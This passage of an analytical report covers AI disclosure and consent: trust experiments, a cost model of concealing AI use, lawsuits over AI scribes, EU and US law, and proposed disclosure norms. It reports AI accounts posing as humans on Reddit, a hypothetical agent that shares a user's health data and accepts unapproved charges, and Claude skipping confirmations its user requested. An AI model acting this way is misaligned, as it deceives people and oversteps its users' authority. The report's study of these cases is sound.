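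Long and colleagues describe the effect on learning as 17% less information retained, which seems to overstate it. Their model estimates that the odds of a correct answer (the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong) fell by 17%. People answered 6.3 of the 8 questions correctly on average. Lowering the odds by 17% from there gives about 6.05 correct answers, a loss of about 4%.

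The paper also reports that disclosure lowered trust in the CDC by an average of 0.18 points across three groups, two that saw a badge and one that read the news afterwards. Nearly all of that drop comes from the group that read the news afterwards, where trust fell by 0.51 points. Trust barely fell in the other two.

People who saw a denial that AI was involved did not rate the posts as significantly more credible than did people who saw nothing about AI. The researchers conclude that audiences don't suspect AI in professional work unless someone mentions it. However, the posts were genuine CDC material that, as far as the researchers knew, was made without AI, so participants had no AI use to notice. The study by Akpinar and colleagues provides better evidence, because its machine-learning experts couldn't reliably pick out abstracts that AI had written.

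*Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025), a smaller experiment with 997 participants, found a similar pattern in preliminary results. A byline crediting AI did not significantly change how credible readers found an article, but they found both the article and its source less credible when they later learned that AI use had been concealed. Schilke and Reimann also found the largest loss of trust when a third party revealed the AI use. All of these studies measured trust within minutes, so they can't show whether it recovers.

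### When hiding pays

In the case of the manager's ChatGPT letter, hiding the AI use has a smaller expected loss than disclosing it when the chance of discovery (*p*) is below *d*/*e*, where *d* is the loss from disclosing and *e* the loss from being found out. The CDC figures can supply values for this rule.

If a health agency cares only about its own reputation, then with *d* = 0.01 and *e* = 0.51, hiding its AI use is better than disclosing it only if the chance of discovery is below 2%. If the agency also cares whether people believe its posts, and values a point of credibility as much as a point of trust, then *d* = 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19 and the threshold rises to 37%.

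The 2% threshold is uncertain, because the experiment's results are also consistent with disclosure lowering trust in the agency by up to about 0.17 points. A drop that large would raise the threshold to a third, even for an agency that cared only about its reputation. If disclosure doesn't lower trust at all, such an agency never gains by hiding its use of AI.

A fine or a damages award adds to *e*. With *d* = 0.19, the total loss on discovery has to exceed *d*/*p* before hiding stops paying:

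| Chance of discovery | Loss needed to make hiding a bad bet | Compared with the measured loss of 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.7 times |
| 10% | 1.9 points | 3.7 times |
| 1% | 19 points | 37 times |

The CDC's trust rating started at 5.6 on a seven-point scale and could fall no lower than 1, so a loss of 19 points is impossible. When the chance of discovery is below about 4%, a loss of trust alone can't deter concealment, and deterrence depends on financial or legal penalties. Better detection and heavier penalties can substitute for each other, and the threshold also falls if people become less bothered by disclosure.

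Heavy penalties can also discourage people who have already concealed their use of AI from admitting it. If they would be penalised almost as heavily for confessing late as for being caught, staying silent will look better unless discovery is almost certain. None of these experiments measured the penalty for a voluntary late confession, because in all of them someone else revealed the AI. A regulator that wants organisations to come forward would need to treat those who confess much more leniently than those who are caught.

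The model counts only the losses of the person who hides the AI, so it counts no loss when nobody discovers the concealment. But the people who weren't told lose something whether or not they find out. In the New York study of AI note-taking, 46 of 103 patients did not agree to the recording after the fuller description. A clinic that recorded them all without asking would have overridden the choice of nearly half, and the model would count no loss if the patients never found out.

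Patients who know about a recording can also choose their words. HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self-censor* (2026) reports from the same study that patients were more likely to hold back about mental health, sexual health and illegal activity. Some patients would therefore say things in front of a hidden recorder that they would otherwise have kept to themselves, even if their doctor didn't mention it out of concern that holding back could lead to worse care.

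### Recordings in the doctor's office

Late in 2025, Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital and clinic group, over a July appointment. He alleges that the clinic used Abridge, an AI tool that records visits and drafts the notes, without telling patients or letting them refuse (de Marco, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). He says the recording came to light only through the notes, which stated that the patient "consented". The complaint alleges that Abridge inserted such statements automatically.

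Saucedo's complaint also says that the clinic apologised and acknowledged the recording when Saucedo got in touch. Sharp has said that it can't comment on pending litigation, and no court has found that it recorded anyone unlawfully.

If the allegation about the notes is true, a template could have produced the false entry without anyone deciding to lie, by recording consent whenever the tool ran, whether or not a clinician had asked. The entry would then be even weaker evidence of consent than a logged approval from a tired software developer, because the developer at least saw a prompt.

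In April 2026 three patients brought a similar suit against two other California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, which also used Abridge. The patients allege in Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that they received no clear notice of the recording or of its transfer to outside servers. They make some claims only "upon information and belief", meaning they think the claims are true but can't yet show it. One such claim is that people may have reviewed recordings to improve the AI.

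Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling on the patients' claims. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* described the Sharp case as still open after the second suit began. It also notes that Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for asking permission. A central factual question is therefore whether clinicians asked, and this may vary by appointment. Some of the Toronto doctors' accounts show how easily a busy clinician can skip asking.

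More suits followed in late 2026, including one in Pennsylvania (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*). In an Ohio suit, a parent claims that Dayton Children's Hospital never mentioned the tool and that Abridge used recordings of children's visits to improve its products. The hospital told Van Alstin that it strongly disputes the allegations (*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

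Courts have treated comparable claims differently. In August 2025 a federal judge in California let a case over an AI assistant that takes pizza orders go ahead, according to Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690*. Letting a case go ahead is not a finding of wrongdoing. In January 2026 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a claim over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics, but Holland & Knight (2026) note that this suit relied only on federal law.

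### What the lawsuits add to the model

Both California suits cite a state law that allows damages of $5,000 per violation, and Saucedo's complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. If a court awarded that amount once for each of 100,000 patients, the total would be $500 million, though class actions often settle for far less.

A large penalty for secretly recording patients may deter clinics very little if few patients collect it in full. Suppose asking permission costs a clinic $10 per patient, counting the clinician's time and the notes that someone must write by hand after a refusal. If every patient who discovered a recording collected $5,000, hiding it would save the clinic money only when the chance of discovery was below one in 500 ($10/$5,000). If those patients collected $50 on average, because most never sue and the others settle, hiding it would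 save money whenever the chance was below 20%. The $10 and $50 are invented for illustration.

One patient can also expose a practice that affected everyone. If each patient had a one in 10,000 chance of noticing the recording and complaining, a clinic with 100,000 patients should expect about ten complaints, while a single doctor with 1,000 patients would probably receive none. A large organisation is therefore likely to be exposed even when almost no patients notice.

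Patients have few ways to check whether a visit was recorded. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes a ruling in which a Washington state judge treated exam-room audio as an administrative aid, much like a doctor's handwritten notes. Under such a rule, patients who suspect a recording have to rely on their chart. Saucedo learned of the recording from the chart entry that allegedly misreported the patient's consent, so the recording might have gone unnoticed if the clinic had left that entry out.

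### The Reddit experiment

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers did not tell users or moderators about the experiment while it ran.

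In their draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI's comments changed minds three to six times as often as human comments did. They also wrote that no user had suggested that AI might have written them. Reddit later said that its systems had detected many of the accounts, but this didn't alert the people arguing with the remaining ones.

The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators informed the forum in April. Users were angry, Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

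The researchers defended the experiment by arguing that society needs to know how persuasive AI can be, and that telling users would have spoiled the test. They are probably right about the second point, but they didn't have to test people without their consent. Researchers can recruit people who agree in advance to take part in discussions that may include an AI.

The case also shows that the model misses the effects on users. They had apparently noticed nothing, so researchers weighing only their own losses would have stayed silent for good. But by then people had already discussed painful subjects with an AI that falsely claimed to have lived through them, and the later announcement couldn't undo that. There is no survey of the forum's members from before and after, so the angry comments can't show how much trust the typical member lost.

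### A feature withdrawn within days

Meta's experience with Instagram was different because everyone could see the feature. It let anyone tag a public Instagram account when generating an AI image, and account holders who objected had to opt out. *Opt-In or Get Out*, an article by Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software, reports that creators spread instructions for turning the feature off and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged people to do so. Within days, Meta reversed course and admitted that the feature had "missed the mark".

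This was formally an opt-out arrangement, but it was silent adoption for account holders who first heard of the feature from another creator's angry post. They were also counterparts rather than users, since other people made the images. A count of the images would have measured how many people liked making them, but not whether the people who could be tagged had agreed.

Discovery was almost certain because the feature only worked in public, but a patient being recorded in an exam room sees at most a phone on the desk. Pressure from users may therefore correct visible features quickly and hidden ones slowly or never, even when the hidden ones do more harm. There are no public figures on how many account holders opted out or whether the reversal restored their trust in Meta.

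### Workers who don't mention AI

Employees also adopt AI silently. A survey published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 57% of the employees surveyed said they had hidden their use of AI and presented AI-made work as their own.

In a 2024 survey of about 17,000 desk workers by Slack, the workplace messaging company, nearly half (48%) said they would be uncomfortable telling their manager that they had used AI for common tasks. Their most common reasons were that it felt like cheating (47%) and that they might seem less competent (46%) or lazy (46%).

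These fears are realistic, given the disclosure penalty that Schilke and Reimann measured. Workers appear to expect a sizeable *d*, while *p* is small for an AI-drafted email to a colleague. An employer that only threatens people who hide their AI use raises *e* but doesn't change *d*. Telling staff which tasks they may use AI for, and treating disclosure as normal, would lower *d*.

The surveys may overstate how many people hide their AI use. People can feel uncomfortable telling a manager about it without hiding it, and some of the 57% may just not have mentioned a tool that nobody asked about. Both surveys were also done before AI use became as common as it is now. If people react less badly to common practices, the figures may already have fallen.

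### Silent adoption compared with asking

No experiment has introduced the same AI tool by opt-in, opt-out and silent adoption and then measured both uptake and trust. The comparison therefore has to draw on different studies, and there are no data for several combinations of adoption method and outcome.

| | Opt-in | Opt-out | Silent adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | 57 of 103 New York patients agreed after the fuller description | About 27 points above opt-in on average, mostly for products other than AI | Everyone the organisation chooses |
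| Trust before any discovery | Slightly lower for the CDC's posts, unchanged for the CDC | No data for AI tools | Unchanged |
| Trust after discovery | No data on consent requests that left something out | No data | Down 0.51 points for the CDC |

The trust figures for opt-in come from the CDC experiment, whose participants were told about the AI but could not refuse it. Being asked might make people trust an organisation more than being told, or it might make them warier, as with the New York patients who found the question itself suspicious.

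Under opt-out, trust probably depends on whether people read the notice. Those who read it should react much like people who saw the badge on the CDC's posts. Those who missed it may feel as deceived as if there had been no notice, even though the organisation can truthfully say it told everyone. If so, an organisation with a poorly designed notice would lose almost as much trust when people discovered the AI use as one that gave no notice.

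People can't decline an AI tool they don't know about, so uptake under silent adoption isn't evidence that they accept it. STAT News' *After hospitals, patients get a turn* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of US medical practices use AI tools that listen to visits. That figure counts practices rather than patients, and it includes practices that ask every patient for consent as well as any that ask none.

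Filling the empty cells would require researchers to keep one group uninformed, which is what the Zurich team did wrong. They could avoid repeating that mistake by recruiting people who agree beforehand that the researchers may withhold details of the service until the end. After telling everyone about the AI, the researchers would track whether people keep using the service over the following months. Volunteers who have agreed to possible surprises would probably react more mildly than patients who find a recording in their notes, so such a study would tend to understate the damage.

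## What do laws require AI systems to disclose, and what counts as consent?

In the European Union, a company whose AI talks to people must make sure they know it is an AI. In the United States, the duty depends on the state, on who is calling whom, and sometimes on whether the person asks if they are talking to an AI. Silence doesn't count as consent under European data protection law, but under US recording law, a person who hears a clear announcement that the call is being recorded and stays on the line has usually consented. Most of these rules are written for companies dealing with consumers, so they fit poorly when a consumer's AI agent phones a company.

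### Who must tell whom under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, applies to providers, meaning those who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. That would rule out the late announcements in the 2019 sales experiment, where some customers learned about the chatbot only after buying.

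Organisations that only use an AI system, which the Act calls deployers, have different duties. They must label deep fakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest, and tell people when an AI is reading their emotions. If a bank buys a ready-made chatbot, the duty to notify customers under the first paragraph falls on the chatbot's maker, not the bank. A bank that builds its own chatbot is a provider, so it has that duty itself.

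The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, a spoken disclosure at the start of a call or an AI label at the top of an email is enough in most cases. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague word like "assistant" does not count as disclosure. The Commission also expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, and wants the AI to answer truthfully whenever someone asks what it is.

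The Commission goes further for agents, which it says must disclose both that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting, so that people know who delegated the task and who is accountable for it. If a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will interact with other people, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. But Article 50(1) requires only that people be told they are dealing with an AI, so a court could reject the Commission's view that agents must also name the user.

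The duty also ends when a human takes over the conversation. A manager who sends staff a letter drafted by ChatGPT owes them no notice under Article 50, because the manager is the one communicating with them and the letter is not a publication on a matter of public interest. If an email assistant writes to the user's landlord by itself, the landlord must be told, but no notice is due if the user has "properly reviewed" the message and sent it. The Commission warns companies not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid the rule, but it is unclear whether clicking "approve" counts as proper review when the user has stopped reading the prompts.

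Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €150,000. Anyone affected can complain to a national authority.

### When the AI is obvious

A provider need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if that would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission would limit this exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt". A code assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot open to the public generally does not, because children and people who know little about AI may use it. A looser reading would exempt most chatbots, since nearly everyone in the British experiment on political persuasion recognised the chatbot without a label.

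The law therefore often requires a label where, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found, it doesn't make an AI less persuasive. But a label is a small burden, and it can inform many people even when most users already know they're talking to an AI. If 2% of a chatbot's million users take it for a human, the label informs 20,000 people.

The Act also exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. Repeating the Reddit experiment in the EU today might therefore not breach Article 50, although research ethics and data protection law would still apply.

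### Marks that software can read

Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and to provide a way to detect the mark. The mark may be a watermark or hidden data in the file, so a landlord who reads the email without running a detection tool won't notice it. The duty doesn't cover standard editing, source code or messages that only machines read.

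New systems have had to comply since 2 August. An amending law, in force since 27 July according to the National Law Review, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. That grace period has just ended, and it never covered the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026) and concluded in July that it was adequate. According to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), that opinion covers the paragraphs of Article 50 on marking, labelling and how to present the information. It does not cover the first paragraph, so the maker of a phone agent has guidelines to follow but no approved code.

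### Three American states

Utah, Maine and California all have laws against AI that passes for human, but each has a different trigger.

The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business to disclose that it is using AI if a consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human. People in licensed occupations must tell clients at the start, even if no one asks, when an AI will collect sensitive data, such as health records, or give advice on which clients may base important decisions. A business is safe from enforcement if its AI identifies itself at the start and throughout the interaction, so even businesses that only have to disclose when asked have a reason to do so from the start. A business can't defend an unlawful statement by arguing that an AI made it.

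Under the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), a business dealing with a consumer must give clear notice if a reasonable consumer could take its AI for a human, whether or not the consumer asks. The law covers speech as well as text, but as *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* points out, it doesn't specify when or how often the business must give notice.

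California's bot law forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity with the intent to deceive them about the content of the communication and so win a sale or a vote (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that this intent is often hard to prove. A company that lets customers assume they are chatting with a person may not break this law. A bill to amend it has been stuck in committee since August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

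| State | What triggers the duty | When notice is due | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | A consumer clearly asks, or a licensed professional uses AI for high-risk services | When asked, or at the start for professionals | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine | A reasonable consumer could take the AI for a human | Not specified | Set by the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| California | Intent to deceive people online for a sale or a vote | Not specified | None in the section itself |

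Maine's maximum penalty is not entirely clear. *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*, a summary by the consultancy CompliancePoint, lists it as $1,000, but the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act allows up to $10,000 for an intentional violation.

*California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026) describes a broader law, signed in September, that will apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These businesses may not present a customer service chatbot as human, on the phone or online. If a customer asks for a person, the business must provide one within 15 minutes or book a callback within one business day. The law therefore gives customers who learn they are talking to an AI a way to reach a person, which a notice alone does not.

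States have gone furthest with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Twelve states have passed laws on them, and nine of the laws take effect only in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Some of the laws require a reminder every three hours, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

### AI voices on American phone lines

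American federal rules on AI phone calls mainly concern consent. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this includes voices generated by AI. A caller therefore needs a person's consent before using an AI voice to call their mobile phone or, with some exceptions, their home line. FCC rules require written consent for marketing calls. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law.

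The caller must also begin by naming the person or business responsible for the call, but the 2024 ruling doesn't require the caller to disclose that the voice is AI. Under the ruling alone, a call that opens with "This is Greenfield Insurance" in a convincing human voice could satisfy the identification rule without mentioning AI. In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose the use of AI at the start of the call.

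Courts may not follow the FCC's reading. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal trial judges can interpret the 1991 Act for themselves. A judge could decide that Congress had in mind recorded messages, not AI that holds a conversation, although the words "artificial voice" make that hard to argue.

### Which rules reach purpose

Few AI laws require anyone to disclose what the AI is trying to achieve, but older rules on selling and campaigning do, whether the speaker is a human or a machine.

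| Rule | That it is an AI | Who is behind it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes | Only for agents, and only in the Commission's guidelines | No |
| Utah and Maine | Yes, once triggered | No | No |
| FCC rules on artificial voices | No | Yes | No |
| EU Consumer Rights Directive, for sales calls to consumers | No | Yes | Yes, the commercial purpose |
| US Telemarketing Sales Rule | No | Yes | Yes, that the call is to sell something |
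| EU regulation on political advertising | No | Yes, the sponsor | Yes, that it is a political advertisement |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the political advertising regulation as a model for regulating persuasive chatbots, which it doesn't currently cover. It requires advertisers who target people with personal data to explain how they chose those people. The two researchers want any notice of a chatbot's purpose to be binding and open to audit.

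The sales rules require only a short statement of purpose, such as that the call is about selling windows. This works because a sales call has one obvious purpose. An assistant that negotiates rent, gathers information about other tenants and reports to a letting agency has several purposes, and none of the laws in the table specifies which of them it must mention.

### What European data protection law means by consent

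The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Consent isn't freely given if refusing brings a disadvantage, so an employer's request to record a meeting is suspect. It isn't specific if one yes covers several unrelated purposes. To be informed, the person must at least know who will use the data and why. Silence doesn't count as consent because it is ambiguous.

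An organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove it, and must make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier data sharing unlawful. If a user agreed to share their address with a restaurant, the sharing remains lawful even if the user changes their mind a minute later.

The Court of Justice applied this standard to defaults in *Planet49* (2019). A German company ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box, which players could untick, allowing cookies to track their browsing. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent, because nobody could tell whether a player had meant to agree or had never read the text or noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery didn't count as consent to the cookies either. Uptake figures for an AI tool that is on by default have the same problem.

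A year later, in *Orange Romania*, the court considered a phone company's contracts, which stated that customers had agreed to the company keeping copies of their identity documents. The court held that such a clause does not prove consent if the company's staff ticked the consent box before the customer signed. A medical note that automatically records the patient's consent would have the same flaw.

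But consent is only one of six grounds on which an organisation may use personal data. Another is "legitimate interests", which requires the organisation to weigh its needs against people's rights and lets people object. Opt-out arrangements can therefore be lawful in Europe without counting as consent. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta had relied on legitimate interests and offered an opt-out. The rules for health data are stricter and usually require explicit consent.

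### Designs that spoil consent

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates people or seriously impairs their ability to choose freely. Its examples include giving one option more prominence, asking again after someone has already chosen, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. The article excludes practices that the GDPR or consumer law already covers. It applies only to platforms that spread users' content to the public, so it probably doesn't cover a private email assistant, and those other laws would apply instead.

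California's privacy law defines consent to exclude agreement obtained through a "dark pattern", an interface that substantially impairs a person's choice. It also excludes accepting broad terms of use or closing a notice. Applied to AI agents, this would mean that a company does not have consent when a user closes a consent screen without choosing. But the definition matters only where the law requires consent, and California generally lets companies collect and share adults' data until they opt out. American websites can therefore often keep tracking people who close a cookie banner.

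### Consent to a recording

US federal law allows a person to record a conversation if one party consents, and that party can be the person recording. Most states have the same rule. About a dozen, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, require everyone's consent, at least for private conversations. The California lawsuits over AI note-taking are based on that requirement.

Consent to record a call is easier to obtain under all-party consent laws than under the GDPR. In Washington, a person has everyone's consent after announcing the recording to everyone on the call and recording the announcement. Those who object can hang up. Under the GDPR, a company relying on consent would need a more active sign of agreement, such as a spoken yes. If callers who refused would otherwise lose the service, the company would also have to let them continue unrecorded.

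Recording a call can break the law in the other party's state even if it is legal where the recording is made. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the state's all-party consent rule to calls that a brokerage's Georgia office had recorded lawfully under Georgia law, because the clients were in California. An AI agent that phones businesses nationwide can avoid the problem by following the strictest state's rule on every call.

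Judges disagree about whether the company that supplies the AI counts as an outsider listening to the call. Some treat it as only a tool, like a tape recorder. Some federal judges in California instead ask whether the company could use the recording for its own purposes, such as improving its models. If it could, they treat it as an outsider that also needs permission.

### One agent, one phone call

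Suppose a tenant tells an AI agent, "Get someone to fix the kitchen tap this week, and keep it cheap." The agent rings a plumbing firm, and a receptionist answers.

In the EU, the agent must tell the receptionist that it is an AI. The provider, not the tenant, is responsible for this notice, because Article 50(1) of the AI Act places no duty on users and the Act exempts private people from deployers' duties. The provider stays responsible however people use the system, so it should build the agent to refuse if a tenant tells it to pose as a human. The Commission interprets the Act as also requiring the agent to name the tenant, but the text doesn't clearly require this, and a tenant who only wants a quote might reasonably prefer not to give a name.

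It is less clear who the provider is when the agent has several makers. Jenkins and colleagues point out that one agent may combine a model, plug-ins and sub-agents from different companies, and that the law assigns duties to roles that don't correspond neatly to those companies. Suppose the tenant is a hobbyist who assembled the agent from free components. The Commission exempts the makers of components that are not themselves AI systems. The exemption for private use covers deployers, not providers, so on a literal reading the hobbyist owes the receptionist the notice. It is unclear whether any authority would pursue such a case.

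None of the three American states' laws seems to apply to this call. Utah's and Maine's laws protect consumers, and the plumbing firm is the seller. Utah's law once covered dealings between businesses too, but the law firm Alston & Bird notes that the state has since narrowed it to consumer transactions. California's bot law covers only online contact. If the plumber used an AI to answer the phone instead, Maine's law could require it to identify itself to the tenant.

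The federal rules could apply if the plumber answers on a mobile phone. The call would then require consent, and it is unsettled whether advertising a number counts as consent to calls from an AI voice. It is also unsettled who counts as the caller. In 2015 the FCC considered who was involved enough in placing a call to have initiated it, and generally said it was the users of calling and texting apps when they chose whom to contact and when. Here the tenant chose the task, but the agent picked the plumber and dialled.

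If the agent keeps a transcript, recording rules apply as well. In a state that requires only one party's consent to record, a tenant who never heard the conversation can hardly count as a party to it unless the law treats the agent's presence as the tenant's. Courts have not settled this. In the EU, the receptionist's voice is personal data. The GDPR exempts the tenant's purely household use of it, but not the AI company's use.

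Then the agent does two things the tenant didn't foresee. It accepts an evening appointment for €90 extra, because the firm has no others this week, and it mentions that the tenant has asthma to get an earlier visit.

Under the GDPR, consent covers different operations that serve the same purpose. If a tenant agreed to share their address so that somebody could fix a tap, that consent probably covers giving it to a second plumber if the first is busy. It doesn't cover disclosing the tenant's asthma, because health data needs explicit consent and the tenant never mentioned the asthma in connection with the tap. A general permission to "do what it takes" would be too vague to cover that disclosure.

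The €90 is a question of contract law, where a general instruction goes further. Most American states have adopted a uniform law under which an electronic agent can make a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. Federal law adds that the agent's action must be "legally attributable" to the person it binds, but doesn't explain when an action that person never expected meets this test. A comparable rule for human agents is that they bind the person they act for when that person gave others good reason to think they had the authority. However, an AI is not a legal person, so it can't be an agent in that sense.

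In countries that enact a model law adopted by the United Nations' trade law commission in 2024, the other side can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that. The €90 charge would probably stand, because people who need a plumber in a hurry often pay extra. A €9,000 boiler purchase would not, because any plumber would wonder why a request about a tap had led to it.

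On that test, the tenant benefits if the receptionist knows the caller is an AI. A receptionist who hears "I'm an AI calling for a tenant" has a reason to ask for confirmation before accepting the boiler order, while one who thinks the tenant is on the line can take the order at face value.

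## What would honest and workable disclosure by AI agents look like?

The law often doesn't ensure that people learn they are dealing with an AI agent. No single rule would fix this, but a combination of three measures would probably come closest. The agent would say at the start that it is an AI, whom it acts for and what it wants. It would stop to ask its user only before a short list of high-stakes actions, and it would carry an identity that software can read. These measures would put honest users at some disadvantage, and making them mandatory would only partly offset that.

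### Five tests

A disclosure norm is honest if people learn anything that would change their decision before they decide, and if it doesn't depend on their inattention. In some versions of the 2019 sales calls, customers learned about the chatbot only after they had paid, which was too late. A company that would lose most of its users if everyone read the notice is depending on their inattention.

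A rule that agents disclose whatever would change the other party's decision needs a limit. A landlord would negotiate differently if they knew the most a tenant would pay, but people don't expect a human negotiator to reveal that. An agent should disclose facts about its own role, such as whom it acts for, what result it is seeking and whether it can make binding promises. It doesn't need to disclose its user's negotiating limits or private affairs.

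A disclosure norm is workable if people still notice the disclosure after many repetitions, if those who break the norm don't ruin those who follow it, and if outsiders can check compliance. The second condition concerns firms that disclose their AI and lose customers to a rival that uses the same AI without saying so. Losing customers only because they would rather not deal with an AI doesn't count, since disclosure exists to let them decide.

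### Announcing that an AI is present

The simplest norm is that an AI always announces itself. Nobody has to judge who might be confused, and an inspector can check compliance with a phone call. The European Commission's guidelines come close to this position.

If the norm covers every use of AI, though, readers soon learn very little from the label. Suppose AI helped with 80 of the 100 emails in someone's inbox, mostly by fixing grammar, and an agent sent 5 of those 80 without anyone reading them first. If all 80 carry the same label, a labelled email has about a 6% chance of being one that nobody read. If only those 5 carry it, every labelled email is one that nobody read. An announcement norm therefore works better if it applies only when an AI acts by itself.

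The EU AI Act and Maine's chatbot law don't require disclosure where it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI. This saves people's attention for notices that tell them something new, and the British experiment on political persuasion suggests that little is lost by omitting the notice in an ordinary text chat. But the company decides what counts as obvious, and a company that profits from people mistaking its AI for a human will tend to decide that no notice is needed.

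To meet that objection, a regulator could ask the company to survey a random sample of customers after their conversations about whom they thought they had been talking to. If none of 300 customers thought it was a person, the share of all customers who think so is very probably below 1%. (When a sample of *n* contains no cases, the upper end of the 95% range is about 3/*n*.) A phone agent would usually fail this check, but a help-page chatbot might pass.

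Gausen and colleagues defend a narrower duty, that an AI must answer truthfully when people ask whether they're talking to one. This takes no time from people who don't care, and it is unusually easy to check. If an agent lies in 5% of its answers, an inspector who makes 59 test calls has a 95% chance of hearing at least one lie, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The duty can't replace an announcement, because people who suspect nothing don't ask, but it helps those who missed the announcement or joined the call late.

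### Saying what the agent is for

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want regulation to cover what a system is trying to do, as well as what it is. Their main evidence is their experiment, in which only the notice that gave the chatbot's purpose and instructions reduced its influence. They also draw on philosophical work arguing that covert influence is wrong because its purpose is hidden. Someone who knows that a stranger is an AI, but not that it works for a letting agency, still can't judge why it is asking about the neighbours' rent.

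Earlier research on sponsored posts found that disclosing the intent to persuade matters mainly when people don't already know about it. An agent that phones a plumber about a tap hardly needs to explain its purpose, but one that makes friendly conversation to collect information does.

In the experiment, however, disclosing the campaign's purpose halved its persuasive effect and made people judge its methods more harshly. But after the two compulsory rounds, people who knew the purpose wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice (3.4 against 3.0 in total). Some of them were probably arguing back, which a campaign with good arguments should be able to withstand.

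A purpose statement can also be false, or useless like "I'm here to help," which would satisfy a badly written rule. To check the binding statements that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want, an auditor could take a random sample of conversations and compare the stated purpose with the instructions the agent had at the time. The company would have to keep those instructions, and the audit would catch only companies that write their real aims in them.

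### Stopping only for costly or irreversible actions

The leading alternative to constantly prompting the user is to ask once at the start and afterwards only before actions that cost a lot or can't be undone, as with the compulsory checks that Zhou and colleagues suggest. The argument is that users have limited attention. An agent should ask if *p* × *c* × *L* is greater than *t*, where *p* is the chance that the user doesn't want the action, *c* is the chance that the user catches it when asked, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, and *t* is the burden of the interruption.

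If the chance that an action is bad (*p*) is 1% and the time a question takes is worth 7 cents (*t*), an agent should ask a fully attentive user about any action that could lose more than $7. A user who catches 13.6% of bad actions, like the testers in Anthropic's study, benefits from a question only when more than about $51 is at stake. For a user who catches 5%, the threshold is $140. If frequent questions make people careless, asking about $10 purchases makes an agent's questions about $500 purchases less useful.

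If an AI model decides which actions are high-stakes, it can misjudge them just as it can misjudge the task, and Claude sometimes skipped questions its user had asked for. Michael and Roesner describe a more predictable method, in which ordinary program code checks each action against fixed rules. Twelve of the 21 research systems they reviewed enforced permissions without relying on an AI's judgement, either through such code or by asking the user. None of the 21 fully combined such enforcement with precisely defined rules and little effort for the user.

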